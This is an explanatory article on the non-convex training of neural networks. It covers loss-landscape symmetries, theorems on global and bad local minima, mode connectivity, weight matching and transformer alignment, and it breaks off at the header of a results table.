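# Non-convex training of neural networks and the many solutions with similar accuracy

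## What a non-convex loss is, and four ways two trained networks can differ

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". It consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between units has a number called its weight. The arrangement of the layers is the network's architecture. Each setting of the weights gives one of the many functions the architecture can express, and training searches for a good setting. Training the same architecture on the same data with the same procedure can produce many different settings that score almost equally well on the usual test. People normally choose which network to use by its score, so it matters how similar the networks are in other respects.

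### How training works and where chance enters

The training loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers, averaged over the training examples. It depends on the weights, so one can think of it as a surface, the loss landscape, with one horizontal direction for every weight and the loss as the height. Gradient descent walks downhill on this surface. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way against its slope. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the usual form of the step as

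θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L_B(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, η is the step size or learning rate, and L_B is the loss on a small batch B of the training data. Working from small batches makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent. One pass through all the data is an epoch, and training often takes many.

A network with a low training loss can still fail on new examples. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training and report test accuracy, the share of these that the network gets right. The held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training data, which makes them in-distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test supports a guarantee about average performance on future data of the same kind. It gives no guarantee about any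 single prediction, or about data of another kind.

Modern networks are often overparameterized: they have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues compare the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The single equation a + b = 1 has a whole line of solutions, and nothing in the equation favours one point on the line over another. What settles the matter in a training run is partly chance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the places where it enters:

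- The starting weights are random draws.
- The training examples arrive in a shuffled order, often with a new shuffle for every epoch.
- Data augmentation alters the examples at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring a picture.
- Some methods, such as dropout, add random operations inside the network during training.
- The hardware and its software libraries may carry out the same calculation in slightly different ways, with different rounding. In one test this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

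A number called the seed fixes most of these choices, so a second run with the same seed repeats them. The seed does not fix the hardware effects, which can only be switched off. Doing so slowed the library that Summers and Dinneen tested by about 15%.

Changing only the random seed gives a spread of results. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, repeated each of 186 experiments 100 times this way, and argue that a model's performance is a distribution and should be reported as one. It seems to matter little which random choice varies. For a language model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights change, 0.0072 when only the data order changes, and 0.0082 when both do. These are rough estimates from five runs each, but varying both clearly does not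 double the spread.

### Convex and non-convex losses

A loss L is convex if the straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, writes the condition for two settings of the weights, here A and B, and any α between 0 and 1:

L((1−α)A + αB) ≤ (1−α)L(A) + αL(B).

A global minimum is a point with no lower point anywhere. A local minimum has no lower point in its neighbourhood, but there may be one further away. On a convex surface every local minimum is also global, so a ball rolling downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest level. A convex loss can have many minima, but every point on the straight line between two of them is also a minimum. For example, the minima of the convex loss ½(a + b − 1)² fill the entire line a + b = 1.

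Linear regression and several other classical methods have convex losses. Neural networks with more than one layer generally do not, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. Their loss surfaces also have saddle points, where the slope is zero in every direction but the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. Saddle points can be distinguished from local minima using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. A point with zero slope is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle point if some are positive and others negative. If an eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian doesn't determine whether the surface rises, falls or stays flat in that direction.

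For decades the worry about non-convexity was that training would stop in a poor local minimum. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, call this worry a primary source of early scepticism about neural networks and say experience has shown it to be misplaced. Part of the accepted explanation is that bad local minima are rare when there are very many weights, though Lavie and colleagues present this as a belief rather than a theorem. A point with zero slope can be a minimum only if the surface doesn't curve downward in any direction, and with a billion weights there are a billion directions in which it could. Most such points are then saddles, and the noise in stochastic gradient descent helps training to leave them.

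Pascanu and colleagues argue that the choice of training algorithm affects only how fast training reaches a solution in a convex problem, but can also affect which solution it reaches in a non-convex one. Tiny differences in the starting weights can also change the result. Summers and Dinneen trained sets of models whose starting weights differed by a single bit, the smallest change that the computer's number format allows. For linear models, whose loss is convex, no test predictions changed. After they added a single fully connected hidden layer, accuracy varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

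### A network with two weights

The smallest network with this behaviour has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies the input x by a weight w1 to get the hidden value, and multiplies that by a second weight w2:

f(x) = w1·w2·x.

Take a single training example, x = 1 with correct answer y = 1, and half the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(w1·w2 − 1)².

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, use the same example to introduce the landscapes of larger networks. The two slopes are

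∂L/∂w1 = (w1·w2 − 1)·w2 and ∂L/∂w2 = (w1·w2 − 1)·w1.

Both are zero only when w1·w2 = 1 or when both weights are zero. When w1·w2 = 1, the loss is zero, and since a square cannot be negative, every such point is a global minimum. These points form a hyperbola with two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. There are infinitely many of them, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1).

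At the origin the loss is ½. The Hessian there has zeros on its diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1 and the origin is a saddle. A small step to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss to about 0.49, and a step to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 0.51. At any of the minima the eigenvalues are 0 and w1² + w2². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of minima, where the loss does not change. The other is the curvature across the curve. It varies from one minimum to the next, which matters in the debate about flat and sharp minima.

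The loss is not convex. The origin is halfway between the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the loss there is ½, whereas a convex loss would have to be zero. The loss also rises between two solutions on the same branch, though by less. For example, it is about 0.16 at (1.25, 1.25), halfway between (2, ½) and (½, 2). Researchers measure rises of this kind, called barriers, between large networks.

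Which solution gradient descent finds depends on where it starts. Lejay and colleagues show that, in the limit of very small steps, w1² − w2² stays constant during training. A start at (0.5, 0.5) therefore leads to (1, 1), a start at (−0.5, −0.5) leads to (−1, −1), and a start at (1.5, 0) leads to roughly (1.62, 0.62). From (0.5, −0.5) the path leads straight to the saddle, but raising either starting weight by any amount turns it towards the positive branch, and lowering either turns it towards the negative branch.

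### Four senses of "different solution"

Two trained networks can differ in their weights, their predictions on in-distribution data, their predictions on out-of-distribution data (data that differ systematically from the training data), and their internal computation (the steps by which they get from input to output). Test accuracy measures none of these directly, so when two models have the same accuracy, we can't tell from that alone which of these differences exist or how large they are.

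Two networks can have different weights without differing in any other way. In the example network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are far apart, on separate branches, yet both compute f(x) = x, so they agree on every input and not only at the training point x = 1. Their hidden values are x and −x, and whether that counts as a different internal computation is a matter of convention. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the conventions in use. Researchers commonly treat two sets of hidden values as equivalent if a sign flip, a rotation or a reordering of the units turns one into the other. Some would allow any invertible linear transformation, while others object that this treats too many sets of values as equivalent. By any of these standards, the two networks compute in the same way. The equivalence is even plainer in a network with two hidden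 units, where swapping the units along with their weights changes the list of weights but leaves the network performing the same multiplications and adding the same terms. Such changes are called symmetries, and large networks have a vast number of them. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore poor evidence that the networks differ in any way a user would notice.

Two networks with the same accuracy can differ in their predictions on ordinary test data, because they may get different examples wrong. If each is right on 90% of the test examples, they may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Summers and Dinneen trained one image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but pairs of these networks disagreed on an average of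 10.7% of the test images.

Two networks that agree on ordinary data can still disagree on unfamiliar data. For example, suppose a model computes g = a·x1 + b·x2, and in the training data x1 and x2 are always equal and the correct answer is their common value. Any a and b with a + b = 1 then give perfect results on the training data and on any test data drawn in the same way. But for the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1, the model returns 1 if a = 1 and b = 0, and −1 if a = 0 and b = 1. This happens even though the loss is convex, because x1 and x2 never differ in the training data. Large networks have both a non-convex loss and training data that leave such choices open. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for a training procedure that can return many models with equivalent test performance. They are concerned that these models can behave very differently in use, and that the test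 score alone gives no grounds for preferring the right one.

Two networks can differ in their internal computation even when they give the same output for every input. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) studies addition on a clock face with p hours, where the sum starts again from zero after p − 1. One system stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers in a table, and another applies one shared rule to all pairs. Both give the same probabilities for every possible question, but changing one table entry alters only that answer, while changing the shared rule alters many. For p = 5, the table allows 100 independent small changes to the predictions and the shared rule allows 4. These counts depend on which parts of each system may be altered, and Lžičař states that predictions alone cannot identify the mechanism.

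Trained networks also show differences of this kind. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines small networks that draw a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. In one that draws a skull, the symmetry of the face is visible in the hidden units. Conventional gradient training usually produces two uncorrelated pathways instead, which together represent the two sides of the face.

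Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their hidden values must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the gap. Matching outputs, however, don't show that the hidden values match. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for two-layer linear networks, which include the two-weight example. With enough hidden units, the hidden values can take almost any form while the outputs on the training data stay perfect. To demonstrate this, they picked a solution whose hidden values trace the outline of an elephant. They also find that networks robust to random noise in their weights have less freedom, because their hidden values must reflect the structure of the task.

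## What has been proved about the minima of neural networks

The two-weight network has infinitely many global minima, and all its local minima are global. Overparameterized networks also tend to have infinitely many global minima. It is harder to determine whether they have bad local minima, meaning local minima that are not global. Researchers have studied this question since the 1980s, and the answer depends on the architecture, the data and how exactly the question is stated.

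### Symmetries

A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, which training adjusts like a weight. It then passes the total through a fixed function σ, the activation function. A network with one hidden layer of h units and a single output computes

f(x) = a1·σ(v1·x + b1) + … + ah·σ(vh·x + bh),

where vj stands for the incoming weights of unit j, bj for its bias and aj for its outgoing weight.

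Reordering the units only reorders the terms of this sum. With 512 hidden units there are 512! possible orders, about 10^1166, and each is a different point in weight space. Some activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh, are odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) explains that for these functions one can also flip the sign of everything going into a unit and everything coming out, and the two flips cancel. This gives 2^512 copies, about 10^154, for each order.

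The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It satisfies σ(αz) = α·σ(z) for any positive α, though it isn't odd. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives the resulting symmetry, in which multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged. Doing this to every unit at once scales one layer up and the next one down. Since α can take any positive value, rescaling produces a continuous curve of equivalent settings. The two-weight network has both kinds of symmetry, since rescaling moves along one branch of the hyperbola, for example from (1, 1) to (2, ½), and a sign flip jumps to the other branch.

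Symmetries like these mean that many different weight settings give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in networks' weights to them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses them to reduce estimates of how many distinguishable functions an architecture can express.

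Because reordering the hidden units does not change the loss, the loss is non-convex unless one hidden unit is enough for the task. If the loss were convex, the average of several global minima would also be a global minimum. But averaging all 512! reorderings of a global minimum gives every hidden unit the same weights, so the averaged network can do no more than a network with one hidden unit.

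Starting weights usually don't favor any particular order of the units, so two training runs will almost never end with corresponding units in the same positions. Researchers can correct for this by aligning the units of separately trained networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. Rescaling causes a different problem because it changes the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes.

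### The dimension of the set of global minima

Cooper (2018) proved in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that when a network has more weights than training examples and can reach zero loss, its global minima generally form a smooth surface. The surface has dimension n − d, where n is the number of weights, counting biases, and d is the number of training examples. The result assumes that the examples have different inputs and one output each, that the network's output depends smoothly on the weights, and that the loss is the sum of squared errors.

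The idea of the proof is to count equations. The loss is zero only if all d errors are zero, and each error gives one equation in n unknowns. A single equation defines a surface of dimension n − 1, and each further equation normally reduces the dimension by one. In the two-weight network, n = 2 and d = 1, and the equation w1·w2 = 1 gives a curve, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

The word "generally" is needed because the result can fail for exceptional data, although an arbitrarily small change to the data makes it hold again. For example, if the correct answer in the two-weight network were 0, the equation would be w1·w2 = 0. Its solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin and so do not form a smooth curve there. Changing the answer to 0.001 makes the solutions a smooth hyperbola again.

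Cooper also worked out the Hessian at these minima. Where all the errors are zero, each squared error curves the surface only in the direction in which that error changes fastest. With d independent directions, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero ones. The two-weight network, for example, has one positive and one zero eigenvalue at every minimum.

If each example has several outputs, every output counts as a separate equation. A network with a million weights, 50,000 training images and ten outputs would have a 500,000-dimensional set of global minima if it can fit the data exactly. Cooper proves that an exact fit is possible for networks that use a smoothed version of the ReLU and have at least d units in the last hidden layer. Most networks are far narrower, but this width is only a sufficient condition, and the dimension count doesn't depend on it. The theorem doesn't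 cover the ordinary ReLU, which has a kink at zero, or the usual classification loss, which approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it.

Symmetries explain only part of this. Every point on the hyperbola of the two-weight network computes the same function, f(x) = x. But a tanh network's only symmetries are reorderings and sign flips, which are separate jumps and can't make up a continuous surface. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that further equivalences can hold at particular weight settings. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights make no difference. Apart from such cases, moving along the set of global minima of a tanh network keeps its outputs fixed on the training examples but changes them elsewhere.

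### The dispute over bad local minima

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviews attempts to show that all local minima are global. Early support came from deep linear networks, which, like the two-weight example, have several layers of weights but no activation function. Kawaguchi extended earlier work on two layers by proving that every local minimum of the squared error is global in such a network of any depth. One version of the theorem requires only that no input feature is a linear combination of the other features and no output is a linear combination of the other outputs. A simple proof replaces the product of the network's layers with a single matrix. Every local minimum of the single-matrix problem is global, and every local minimum of the deep network has the same loss as one of these. But this is weak evidence about ordinary networks, because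 a deep linear network can represent only the functions that a single matrix can.

Choromanska and colleagues tried to analyze nonlinear networks with a method from physics. A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms interact with random strengths, and its energy is a polynomial with random coefficients. To write a network's loss in this form, they first removed the ReLUs through an assumption that Sun and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic, which essentially leaves a linear network. They then made other assumptions under which the coefficients are random and Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, one can calculate how many points with zero slope to expect at each level of loss. In this model, local minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum, and points with many downward directions have a higher loss. This supports the common belief that large networks have few bad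 minima. In a real network, though, the data and the architecture determine the coefficients, so it isn't clear that the result applies.

Width looked like a better explanation, since wide networks are easier to train in practice. An older theorem, long accepted, held that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (another S-shaped function) has no bad local minima if it has at least as many hidden units as training examples. But the proof showed only that a tiny nudge from any point can reach the start of a descending path to a global minimum. A bad local minimum on a flat stretch can also have such a path nearby, because a tiny step uphill can lead to a long, gentle descent that runs alongside the flat stretch and past its end to lower ground.

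Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, showed that the theorem itself is false. They constructed bad local minima for networks of any depth and width, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units. The activation function only has to be smooth near some point where its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero. The result needs at least three training examples. They also proved that, for a wide class of activation functions, networks trained on only one or two examples have no bad local minima.

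The construction has two limitations. First, it works for almost any inputs, but the correct answers must be chosen to suit it, and randomly drawn answers have zero probability of doing so. Ding and colleagues relaxed this requirement for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and a single input feature, where a set of answers with positive probability is enough. Second, the number of examples must exceed p²/2 + 3p/2, where p is the number of input features. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 features each, so the construction would need more than 4.7 million of them, but the training set has 50,000.

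Bad minima are easier to find with ReLUs. In the smallest case, the loss is (1 − σ(w))², where σ is the ReLU. For every negative w the unit returns 0, so the loss is 1 and the slope is zero. In larger networks, one can put every unit in its linear range, so the network behaves locally like linear regression. The best linear fit is then a local minimum, and a bad one if the network could fit the data better. Ding and colleagues proved that, for activation functions with a straight segment, including the ReLU, bad minima exist for almost all inputs and answers if every hidden layer is wider than the input and the network can fit the data.

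Ding and colleagues add that this doesn't make wide networks hard to train. Wide networks can still satisfy the weaker condition of having no bad valleys. The weight settings with a loss of at most c may form several disconnected regions, and a bad valley is one of these regions that contains no global minimum. Sun and colleagues report a theorem that there are no bad valleys if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples and the activation function is strictly increasing or decreasing and takes every real value. From any point, there is then a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises above its starting value.

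The ReLU doesn't meet these conditions, but a related theorem covers every continuous activation function. It rules out basins that are surrounded by higher loss and contain no global minimum. Any bad local minima must therefore lie on plateaus where the loss falls somewhere along the edge. This reconciles the positive and negative results, but gradient descent can still get stuck on a plateau, because the gradient there is zero and gives no direction toward the edge.

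### Networks only slightly wider than necessary

Few real networks have a hidden layer with as many units as there are training examples. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, studied narrower ones by dividing weight space into regions. For each training example, a ReLU unit is either on or off, and all weight settings with the same on-off pattern form one region. Within a region the loss is smooth, and its gradient is

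∇L = Jᵀe,

where e is the list of the d errors and J is the table of slopes of the d outputs with respect to the weights. If the d rows of J are linearly independent, the gradient can be zero only when every error is zero. Any point with zero slope is then a global minimum.

For one hidden layer of h units, they proved that all but a small fraction ε of the patterns have this property when p·h ≥ d and h is at least a constant times log(d/(ε·p)). With d = 50,000 images of p = 3,072 features each, the first condition needs only 17 hidden units. Unless p is at least d, however, the count includes patterns that no weights can produce on the given data. A separate theorem gives a similar result for the volume of the good regions if the training inputs are not too alike.

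The results are more complete for inputs with a single feature. In that case, 2d·ln(d/ε) hidden units are enough, or about 1,840 for d = 100 examples and ε = 1%. The count includes only patterns that can occur. With enough units of both signs, most of these regions also contain global minima, which form a set with d fewer dimensions than the region. This dimension agrees with Cooper's count, even though the ReLU isn't smooth.

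Even a small share of weight space can attract many training runs. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studies this with a fixed "teacher" network of 17 ReLU units that supplies the correct answers and a "student" network that learns from unlimited data. From 10,000 random starts, only 13% of students with 17 units reached the global minimum. Most of the others ended at bad minima, with loss values in a few narrow bands. In these minima, some of the student's units point in the opposite direction to the teacher's, and the remaining units compensate so well that no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

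One extra unit raised the success rate to 59%, and two raised it to 99.6%. The gain depends on the training set-up. In a second comparison, two extra units gave a success rate of 78% when only the hidden weights were trained and 99.5% when the output weights were trained as well.

Extra units don't always remove the bad minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, found a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units for which every student with three or more units has a bad minimum. The minimum persists in wider students because splitting a unit into several with the same direction can leave the function unchanged. This is consistent with the theorem about hollows, because the loss here is an average over infinitely many inputs, and no network has that many units.

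Changing the architecture can remove bad minima when adding width does not. Zimmermann and colleagues added a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output, and proved that it removes every bad minimum with non-negative output weights. They assumed that the student is at least as wide as the teacher, that the teacher's output weights are positive, and that the incoming weights of the teacher's units all lie in one plane.

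### Minima at infinity

Splitting a hidden unit also turns a point where the loss has zero slope into a line of such points in the larger network. The split copies the unit and divides its outgoing weight a between the copies as γa and (1 − γ)a. For every γ, the network computes the same function and the slope of the loss stays zero.

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels that run nearly parallel to such lines. Along a channel, the loss keeps falling ever more slowly as the incoming weights of two units become equal and their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

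The two units don't simply cancel. Suppose they receive z + ε and z − ε, and have outgoing weights 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Together they contribute

(σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε)) / 2ε,

which approaches σ′(z), the slope of the activation function, as ε shrinks. In general the pair approaches c·σ(v·x) + (u·x)·σ′(v·x). The second term is a gated linear unit: σ′ determines how much of the linear function u·x gets through. The network thus gains a kind of unit that its architecture doesn't contain, and the exact version lies at infinity.

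Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks from standard random starts on several regression tasks. In every task, a substantial share of the runs entered channels, and this happened more often when the target function was rough. These runs reached losses similar to those at ordinary minima. Such a run is easy to mistake for one that has stopped at a flat minimum, because the slope along the channel shrinks in proportion to ε³. The evidence that channels lead to minima at infinity is mostly numerical, and Martinelli and colleagues had not yet measured how common channels are in large models.

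For a tiny network with two hidden units, they found that the lowest loss lies at the end of a channel, so no finite setting of the weights is a global minimum. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems about valleys and hollows assume that a global minimum exists.

### Which minimum a run reaches, and how it does on new data

Gradient descent can fail even when the loss surface has no bad valleys, meaning that from every point that isn't optimal, a path that never climbs leads to lower loss. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, proved this for tree tensor networks, a generalisation of deep linear networks that can compute some logical functions. One such function is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1. Gradient descent cannot learn parity in a reasonable number of steps when the chosen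 inputs are not known in advance. The likely obstacle is a set of very flat saddle points. Near such a point, the loss falls only as a high power of the distance moved, at least k/2 for parity of k inputs.

Other theorems guarantee that gradient descent reaches zero training loss, but only for extremely wide networks. In 2019 Ding and colleagues put the required number of units on the order of d⁶ or more. The weights in these networks barely move from their starting values, unlike in practical training.

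A guarantee of zero training loss would still imply nothing about accuracy on new data, as Cooper's construction shows. If we add a new input with any answer, right or wrong, to the d training examples, a network whose last hidden layer has at least d + 1 units can fit all d + 1 examples exactly, so one of the global minima for the original d examples gives that answer. The same argument works for an entire test set if the layer is wide enough. The global minima then include settings that get every test example right and settings that get every one wrong. The theorems about minima do not give the probability that a training run ends at either kind.

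## Whether separately trained networks are joined by low-loss paths

Cooper's dimension count implies that the global minima of an overparameterized network usually form a large surface, but it doesn't imply that the surface is connected. In the two-weight network, the minima form two separate pieces, the branches of the hyperbola. To investigate whether the minima of larger networks are connected, researchers train two networks and measure the loss at points between their final weights, A and B.

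### The barrier

The barrier is the largest rise in loss on the straight line from A to B, compared with the interpolated loss of the two ends:

barrier(A, B) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L((1−α)A + αB) − [(1−α)L(A) + αL(B)] }.

Some researchers subtract the mean loss of the two ends instead, which makes little difference when the ends have similar losses. A convex loss never has a barrier. Two solutions, also called modes, are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, and mode connected if any low-loss path joins them, straight or curved.

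In the two-weight network, the barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is ½, the loss at the origin. Flipping the signs of the second solution turns it into (1, 1), which lowers the barrier to 0. Some pairs, such as (1, 1) and (−2, −½), also need rescaling. Flipping the signs of the second solution turns it into (2, ½) and lowers the barrier from 0.63 to 0.008, and rescaling the hidden unit then lowers it to 0.

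Every path between the branches, straight or curved, passes through a point where one of the weights is zero, and the loss there is ½. Adding a second hidden unit makes a zero-loss path possible. The network then computes f(x) = (a1·v1 + a2·v2)·x, where v1 and v2 are the incoming weights and a1 and a2 the outgoing ones. Suppose the second unit's weights are zero at both ends of the path, and the first unit's weights go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The straight line still has a barrier of ½. But if both (v1, v2) and (a1, a2) equal (cos θ, sin θ), the sum in brackets is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ, so turning θ from 0° to 180° leads from one solution to the other with zero loss throughout.

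### Curved paths between large networks

In 2018 two groups found curved low-loss paths between large image classifiers. Many researchers had thought that separate runs end at isolated minima, since the loss on the straight line between them is high. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured test error along such lines in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. Halfway between two VGG-16 networks trained from different starting weights, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten categories. For two types of residual network, which add each block's input to its output, the worst errors were 80% and 66%.

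They then looked for a path with a single bend at some third setting of the weights, C. The search keeps A and B fixed and starts C at their midpoint. At each step it picks a random point on the two-part path, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves C to lower that loss. On the resulting paths, training loss and test error were nearly constant. The paths aren't unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart, ended with bends 29.6 apart.

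Draxler and colleagues discovered such paths independently of Garipov and colleagues, using a method from quantum chemistry. Sun and colleagues point out that Draxler's search lowers the highest loss on the path, while Garipov's lowers the average loss. A path with a low average loss could in principle still have a narrow peak.

*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) applied Garipov's method to networks trained in different ways, including with different optimizers, with different batch sizes and from a deliberately poor starting point. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that the solutions people find in practice are all connected, and that calling them local optima is a misnomer. Experiments support this claim for the pairs of networks that researchers have tried, but it is provably false for some small networks.

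### Straight paths after a shared start

If two runs share the first part of their training, they can also end at solutions with no barrier on the straight line between them. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random augmentation. They counted the copies as connected if the error on the line between them rose by less than 2 percentage points.

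With k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights, and the error along the path between them rose to the level of random guessing in all but a small network for handwritten digits. But the copies were connected if they separated after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or after 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues also gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split, and the result was the same.

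Frankle and colleagues used the same test to explain why some networks can train to full accuracy on their own after most of their weights are removed (pruned), while others can't. They found that the sparsest pruned networks succeeded only when their copies were connected in this way.

Yunis reports that the low-loss region extends beyond single lines and contains the high-dimensional convex hull of several runs' endpoints, meaning all weighted averages of their final parameters. Simple measures of convexity don't obviously change when a run becomes committed to such a region, so it isn't clear what causes this.

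### The one-basin conjecture and weight matching

Separately trained networks have their hidden units in different orders, and this alone could produce a barrier between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that it accounts for nearly all of the barrier. If so, one could reorder the units of most solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds so that no barrier remains between any two of them, and all these solutions would then lie in a single basin.

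To test this, one has to find the right order. A ResNet-50 has about 10^55109 possible orders, so trying them all is out of the question. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, look for the order that brings the weights of network B as close as possible to those of network A. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard in networks with more than one hidden layer, but a single layer is easy if the others stay fixed. Their weight-matching algorithm uses this:

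1. Choose a hidden layer at random and keep the order of all other layers fixed.
2. For every unit in A's layer and every unit in B's, multiply their incoming weights pairwise and add up the products. Do the same for their outgoing weights. The total measures how similar the two units are.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the greatest total similarity. This is a standard assignment problem with fast exact solutions.
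4. Reorder B's units to match, and go on to the next layer.
5. Repeat until a pass through all layers changes nothing.

The algorithm uses no data and takes from seconds to a few minutes. It always stops, but not necessarily at the best order.

After matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, they eliminated the barrier between residual networks only by making the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. They also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering can connect, so if the conjecture is true, the reason is how training works, not the architecture. Consistent with this, they couldn't find a reordering that connected the networks early in training.

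Failing to find a good order of the hidden units doesn't refute the conjecture, since there are too many orders to check. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a weaker result for linear networks with invertible weight matrices. If the hidden layers have at least two units, then after a suitable reordering, a zero-loss path connects any two global minima, though the path may be curved.

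*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that experiments of this kind align only two networks at a time. If B's neurons are reordered to match A's, and C's are reordered to match A's, there may still be a barrier between the reordered B and the reordered C. A single basin requires one order for each network that works with all the others, which the existing evidence didn't show. The paper did find that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, so the single-basin claim may hold at large widths.

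### Transformers

Reordering does much less for transformers, which have more symmetries. A transformer layer has an attention part, in which each position in a text or image collects information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which is an ordinary hidden layer. Both parts read from a list of numbers that runs through the whole network, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, distinguish four classes of symmetry, each of which contains the one before:

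- **Permutations** reorder units. They apply to hidden layers with any activation function that acts on each unit separately.
- **Semi-permutations** can also split a unit into several weighted parts that add up to the original. They apply to ReLU layers and to attention heads, the parallel units of the attention part.
- **Orthogonal transformations** rotate or reflect the residual stream. The network's output stays the same if every layer that reads from the stream or writes to it makes the matching adjustment.
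- **Invertible transformations** apply inside an attention head, where certain weight matrices matter only through their product. One can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse.

Theus and colleagues start from weight matching and then improve the alignment by gradient descent, a method they call learned matching. Each step mixes the two networks in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, computes the mixture's loss on a batch of training data, and adjusts the transformation of B to lower that loss. These adjustments don't change the function B computes.

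For small vision transformers, which classify images, the barrier on CIFAR-10 was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 after weight matching and 0.00 after learned matching. With only permutations of the residual stream allowed, learned matching left a barrier of 0.45. For two small GPT-2-type language models, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 1.57 with weight matching and to 0.41 with learned matching. Learned matching hardly changed the order of the units, and nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

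Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to much larger public models and let both networks change. They kept the order of units from weight matching and learned rotations and invertible transformations for A and B together. The table gives their results for some of the pairs, with perplexity on Wikipedia text for the language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that always spread its prediction evenly over 15 possible next words would have a perplexity of 15.

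| Pair of networks | Barrier before | Barrier after | Two ends | Worst point between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
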